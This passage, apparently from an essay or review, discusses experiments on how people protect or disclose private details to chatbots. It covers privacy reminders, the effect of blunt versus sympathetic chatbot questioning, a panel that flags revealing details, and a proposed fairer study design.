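Some people don't protect their privacy even when doing so is easy. In the experiment by Ive and colleagues, participants could always decline to answer, yet younger people and those with expertise in the field often forgot to protect themselves. The researchers suggested that even experts might need reminders. The university's promise of anonymity may partly explain this result. Five of the ten students also left training on when the setting was in front of them.

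The results from the inquisitive chatbots suggest that seeing the risk matters at least as much as having a privacy tool. Participants had no privacy panel, but many invented or blurred details when a chatbot questioned them bluntly. Few did so when it was sympathetic, although they could have given false answers just as easily. When people can't see which words reveal what they want to hide, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, even determined efforts to hide it usually fail.

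The students' use of the panel doesn't prove they had wanted privacy all along, either. One student hadn't thought dates of birth were important until the panel flagged them, and then decided they must be. Another masked names she was usually happy to share. A warning may persuade people to hide more than they otherwise would, just as a sympathetic tone can persuade them to disclose more and reversing a default can change what they agree to. A fairer test would give the panel to a random half of ordinary users for several months of their own conversations, then make everyone in that half choose whether to keep it.
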